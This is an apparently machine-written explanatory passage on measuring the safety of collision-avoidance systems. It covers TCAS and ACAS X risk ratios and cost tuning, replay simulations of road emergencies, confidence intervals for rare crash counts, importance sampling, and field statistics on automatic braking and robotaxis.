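Out of 10,000 near collisions that would happen without TCAS, the system prevents 9,872 and causes 31 new ones if both crews respond, or about 318 prevented for each one caused. If one crew ignores its instructions, the system prevents 9,466 and causes 427, or about 22 for each one caused. The risk ratio is still below 10 percent, even though the induced risk is about 14 times as high as when both crews respond.

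The increase comes from assuming that the other aircraft's crew will comply with TCAS. Two TCAS units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends, which is dangerous if only one complies. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after both descended. One crew was following TCAS's instruction, while the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the crew that was complying.

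Version 7.1 improved the rules for such reversals. When one crew did not respond, it lowered the induced risk from 4.49 to 4.27 percent, while the unresolved risk hardly changed, from 5.36 to 5.34 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from causing fewer near collisions, which could not be seen from the risk ratio alone.

### How the choice of encounters changes the result

A system's risk ratio depends on the encounters used to measure it. Against aircraft without TCAS, TCAS version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 12.3 percent in Espindle and colleagues' model of US traffic and 22.1 percent in a European model. Aircraft in the European model climb and descend more often, and TCAS estimates altitude less accurately during climbs and descents. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives the international limit for encounters with aircraft without TCAS as 18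 percent. If that limit applied to both models, the same software would pass only in the US model. A robotaxi developer who measures induced collisions on wide suburban roads should likewise expect a different result in a dense city.

The simulated encounters also included only two aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that a system tuned to maximize separation from one aircraft may create a conflict with another. Version 7.1 seemed likely to raise this risk, because it tells some pilots to level off where the previous version let them keep climbing or descending at a slower rate.

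Espindle and colleagues therefore replayed encounters recorded by a radar near Boston, including any third aircraft in the area. The simulated aircraft followed its recorded path until TCAS issued an instruction, after which a pilot model controlled it. The change caused no additional alerts involving third aircraft. But the researchers could reproduce only about a quarter of the recorded sequences, which left at most about 130 encounters. If the change caused such an alert in 2.3 percent of encounters, a sample of 130 would still contain none about 5 percent of the time.

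### Tuning the costs in ACAS X

Regulators still require TCAS, but its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), has also become an international standard. TCAS uses many hand-written rules, while ACAS X uses a table of penalties. Its designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing an instruction, strengthening it or reversing it. As with the braking threshold for a car, the ratio between these penalties determines how readily the system acts. If the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 10 for an instruction, the instruction is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than 0.1 percentage points.

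Computers calculate the table with dynamic programming, a method that works backward from the moment of a possible collision. In the version that issues climb and descent instructions, each entry covers a combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time left. The costs at the last moment are easy to assign, because the aircraft are either too close or not. The cost of an action one step earlier is:

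expected cost = cost of the action now + Σ (probability of each next situation × lowest expected cost from that situation)

The computer repeats this calculation for every situation at each earlier step. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that there may be as many as 10 million situations, but that a desktop computer can solve the problem in about ten minutes. In flight, the system looks up the costs in the finished table once a second and averages them over the positions that the aircraft might be in.

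The designers of ACAS X supply the penalties and a probability model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond, and the computer finds the action with the lowest expected penalty for each entry in the table. ACAS X therefore does not learn its logic from data, which avoids the training faults described earlier, such as a policy never encountering a rare danger. But if the model or the penalties are wrong, the table can contain bad actions.

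Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait until it is clear which one will be higher, because an early instruction might send the pilots the wrong way. The table also gives no instruction when it is too late for a climb or descent to prevent a collision. Withholding action is more reasonable here than in Uber's test car, because any midair collision is likely to be catastrophic.

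Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, describe nine rounds of tuning over 15 months. After each round, the team compared ACAS X with TCAS and changed the costs behind any undesirable behavior:

| Behavior | First round, compared with TCAS | Change to the costs | Last round, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing an instruction | Nearly five times as often | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for a second one | About two-thirds less often |
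| Sending an aircraft through the other's altitude | 54% more often | Adjusted to favor this only when the aircraft are closing fast vertically | 53% less often |
| Ordering a disruptive climb or descent | More often | Higher cost for alerts, plus a cost for departing from the current vertical speed | 28% less often |

In one first-round encounter, ACAS X reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. But ACAS X was already substantially safer than TCAS by risk ratio in that round, so a team that looked only at that overall measure would have had no reason to change the software.

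By the last round, induced risk had fallen from 1.62 percent under TCAS to 0.81 percent under ACAS X, and unresolved risk had fallen from 1.90 to 0.67 percent. Because unresolved risk fell further, induced near collisions made up 55 percent of the remaining risk, up from 46 percent under TCAS. As a system gets better at preventing collisions, the ones it causes can become the majority of those that remain, even as their number falls.

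The final version also issued 59 percent fewer alerts, according to the paper's summary. This matters for safety because pilots may ignore a system that alerts too often. More than 80 percent of TCAS alerts around busy US airports occur during normal operations. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, writes that TCAS alerts so often during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often suppress its instructions.

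### Replaying a road encounter without the maneuver

A vehicle developer can use the same method on recorded emergencies by simulating each one twice, once with the avoiding action and once without it. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 hard stops and the simulations give these results:

| | Collision if the car brakes | No collision if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision if it drives on** | 90 unresolved | 300 prevented |
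| **No collision if it drives on** | 20 induced | 9,590 unaffected |

Braking reduces the number of collisions from 390 to 110. The risk ratio is 110/390, or 28 percent. Unresolved collisions account for 23 percentage points of this, and induced collisions account for 5. The developer should also record the impact speed in the 90 unresolved collisions, because braking may have made them much less severe.

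The weak point of the simulation is how other road users behave once the first car's actions are changed. If the first car braked in the recording and the simulation removes that braking, the driver behind still slows down as recorded, now for no reason. If the simulation instead adds braking that never took place, the car behind follows its recorded path into the braking car. The developer therefore has to replace the recorded drivers with models that react, and the number of induced collisions can depend heavily on those models.

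Suppose two cars with equal braking ability are traveling at 45 mph, 20 meters apart, and the front car brakes hard. A rear driver who reacts in 0.9 seconds stops with about 2 meters to spare, while one who takes 1.1 seconds hits the front car. If the developer assumes reaction times are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds, about 17 percent of such stops end in a collision, compared with 60 percent if the range is 0.6 to 1.6 seconds. Publishing only one of these results would hide most of the uncertainty. Espindle and colleagues handled a similar problem by giving separate results for crews that respond and crews that don't.

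The same question applies to Cruise's conclusion that its updated software would have avoided the 2022 left-turn crash. If the simulated Prius always followed its recorded path, the test assumed that its driver would have steered the same way even with the taxi in a different place. That assumption may be reasonable if the driver had already planned to go straight, but not if the driver swerved because the taxi had stopped.

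A developer can check a driver model against recorded hard stops. If the model predicts that drivers behind will hit the car in 3 percent of those stops, but they did so in only 0.3 percent, the model overestimates induced collisions tenfold.

### Simulations of evasive steering

Arab and colleagues used simulation to compare emergency steering with braking alone. In the simulations, a truck blocks the road at a T-junction, and the approaching car can brake in a straight line, steer around the truck, or use a controlled skid to get past. They ran 1,880 simulations, but their main comparison uses 1,165 of them, all on a dry road. The car avoided the truck in 81 percent of runs with evasive steering and 45 percent with braking alone. The mean residual impact speed, the car's speed when it hits the truck, was 9.0 km/h with the skid and 18.9 km/h with braking alone.

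These averages probably count every avoided collision as zero, since the car approached at 30 to 72 km/h and often had little time to brake. If so, the crashes that did happen averaged about 47 km/h with evasive steering (9.0/0.19) and 34 km/h with braking (18.9/0.55). Steering avoided many of the easier cases, so the remaining crashes had the least time or the highest speed, and their higher average does not mean that steering made them worse. The 9 km/h average is probably not the speed of a typical crash with this system.

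The 81 percent also comes from evenly spaced combinations of speed and available time, not from real emergencies. At 57 to 72 km/h, the skid avoided the truck in 48 percent of runs and braking in 18 percent, so a fleet that mostly meets trucks at those speeds would prevent far fewer collisions than the overall figure suggests.

The simulations did not model secondary collisions. In their hazard analysis, Arab and colleagues note that a needless maneuver could cause a rear-end crash and that a late one could bring the car into conflict with oncoming traffic. But the simulations included no other traffic and varied only the car's speed, the time to collision, the road's grip and the width of the gap. The results therefore show how well the car avoids the original hazard but give no estimate of the hazard that avoidance creates.

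Even a modest rate of secondary collisions could cancel the benefit of steering. In 100 such emergencies, steering prevents 36 more collisions with the truck than braking does. If hitting an oncoming car is five times as harmful as hitting the truck, steering does more harm than braking when it causes more than about 7 crashes with oncoming cars. Simulations with oncoming and following vehicles could show whether the actual number of these crashes is closer to 1 or 20.

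### What a rare count can support

Developers can avoid assumptions about drivers' reactions by counting real crashes, but those are often too rare to support a firm conclusion. Cruise reported one crash like the one on Geary Boulevard in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. If crashes happen independently and the expected number is m, the probability of seeing k of them is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

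A 95 percent confidence interval leaves out values of m, the expected number of crashes, that would make the observed count very surprising. If m were below 0.025, there would be less than a 2.5 percent chance of seeing any crashes, and if it were above 5.57, there would be less than a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one or fewer. Dividing the 123,560 turns by these limits gives a crash rate between about one in 4.9 million turns and one in 22,000. The higher rate is 220 times the lower one, so we can't infer much from the count about how dangerous the behavior was.

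Showing from crash counts that the July 2022 update helped would take even more driving. Suppose the fleet made N more left turns with the new software and had no such crash. If the update had changed nothing, the probability that the only crash came before it would be 123,560/(123,560 + N). That probability drops to 5 percent only after about 2.3 million turns without such a crash. This is one reason developers rely on simulation to test a repair.

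Judging the braking also requires a crash rate per activation, rather than per left turn. If Cruise's emergency feature activated in 1,000 of those turns, one activation in 1,000 led to this kind of crash. To judge whether the feature did more good than harm, an evaluator would also need to know how many front-end collisions the other 999 activations prevented.

Aviation has better records of when its avoidance systems activate. Katz and colleagues explain that both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast details by radio whenever they issue an instruction, and that researchers and regulators collect this data. Holland and colleagues had more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas. If regulators similarly required robotaxi companies to report every emergency maneuver, outsiders could calculate the share that led to a collision.

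### Importance sampling

Simulations can also contain too few crashes to be useful. Importance sampling solves this by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then applying the same kind of correction as for oversampled training data:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) × Σ (weight of each simulated trip that ends in a crash)

The weight is again a situation's share of real trips divided by its share of simulated trips. Suppose a motorcycle is close behind the car during a hard stop in 1 of 10,000 real trips, but the developer puts one there in half of 2,000 simulated trips. Each of those 1,000 trips has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 40 of them end with the motorcycle hitting the car, the estimated rate is 40 × 0.0002/2,000, or one such crash in 250,000 trips. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need an average of 250,000 simulated trips to see one.

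Espindle and colleagues applied this method by drawing 95 percent of their encounters from those in which the aircraft would pass within about 500 feet of each other horizontally. They got the same probability of a near collision as with ordinary sampling, 0.0030 per encounter, but needed only a fraction of the simulations. The method also gave them a much larger number of difficult encounters in which to look for faults.

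In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. They trained the surrounding vehicles to make risky moves more often than real drivers do, then weighted the results to correct for the added risk. They estimated about one crash per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in their data. This is weak evidence about the safety of commercial robotaxis, but it shows that the method can measure a crash rate without hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

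Importance sampling corrects only for how often the simulation includes a danger. If real motorcycles follow closely in 1 in 1,000 trips, not the assumed 1 in 10,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. If the simulator contains no motorcycles, the estimate is zero no matter how many trips it runs.

Another of Liu and colleagues' tests shows how overreaction can look safe when a test leaves out a road user. When a vehicle cut in ahead, Autoware had no collisions in 36 test cases and passed, although it reacted too strongly 81 percent of the time. The researchers varied only the speed and distance of the vehicle cutting in, so the test could not show whether the reaction endangered someone behind.

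### Field statistics on automatic braking and robotaxis

Cars with automatic emergency braking are common enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of cars without it. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 US states. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50 percent less often than the same models without them. But other vehicles ran into the back of these cars 20 percent more often.

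Every front-to-rear crash between two cars involves one that strikes and one that is struck, so an average car without the system strikes another car about as often as it is struck. If each happens 10 times over some period, a car with the system strikes 5 times and is struck 12 times. Its total falls from 20 crashes to 17, a 15 percent reduction, which is much smaller than the headline 50 percent reduction in striking crashes.

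The increase may come from harder or more frequent braking, but the study doesn't prove this, because people who pay for optional safety equipment may also drive differently or in different places. Cars that had only low-speed automatic braking were struck 12 percent less often than similar cars, so automatic braking doesn't necessarily cause an increase. The increase should also shrink as more cars get the system, because the car behind will more often be able to brake automatically too.

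Newer data suggest that the main benefit has grown. In 2025, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, estimated that automatic braking prevented 46 percent of relevant front-to-rear crashes for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. These figures count crashes in which the equipped car struck another vehicle, so they don't measure whether such cars are still struck from behind more often.

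*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis were involved in 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 92 percent fewer with pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85 percent less frequent, though this figure is based on very few crashes.

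These differences are large, even counting crashes caused by the cars' own evasive maneuvers. If needless braking or stopping led to many injuries, the overall reduction would be smaller. But the comparison is with human drivers, not with the same cars without a particular maneuver. So an evasive feature could cause more injuries than it prevents, and the car could still be much safer than a human driver because it doesn't speed or get distracted. The data also end before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so they don't cover the cars that later entered closed freeway lanes.

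### How a good total can hide a bad trade

In the replay example, braking reduced collisions from 390 to 110, a drop of 72 percent. Suppose the 300 prevented collisions were minor bumps with a severity of 2 each, and the 20 induced ones were motorcycles hitting the car from behind, with a severity of 50 each. Braking then prevents 600 units of harm but causes 1,000, so it does more harm than good unless it also makes the 90 unresolved collisions much less severe.

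Aviation can largely ignore this problem because its risk ratio compares near collisions of the same kind. For road crashes, the developer has to enter total harm in each cell of the table, not the number of collisions. It also helps to record who was hurt, since braking in this example shifts risk from the car's passengers to motorcyclists.

A total can also hide situations in which the maneuver does harm. Suppose that, per million miles, braking prevents 200 units of harm on city streets and causes 50 on freeways. A fleet that drives 90 percent of its miles in cities has a net benefit of 175 units per million miles, which looks good in a safety report, but the fleet could do better by braking differently on freeways.

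A software update may also prevent some crashes and cause others. Espindle and colleagues counted the two separately by running the same encounters with both versions of TCAS. For encounters in which one crew did not respond, they estimated that version 7.1 would prevent 187 near collisions per billion flight hours that the old version allowed, and cause 6.3 new ones. That is about 30 prevented for each one caused, although their text gives the ratio as 3.7. A vehicle developer who runs the same comparison can list the scenes that the update made worse, and engineers can examine each one before releasing the software.
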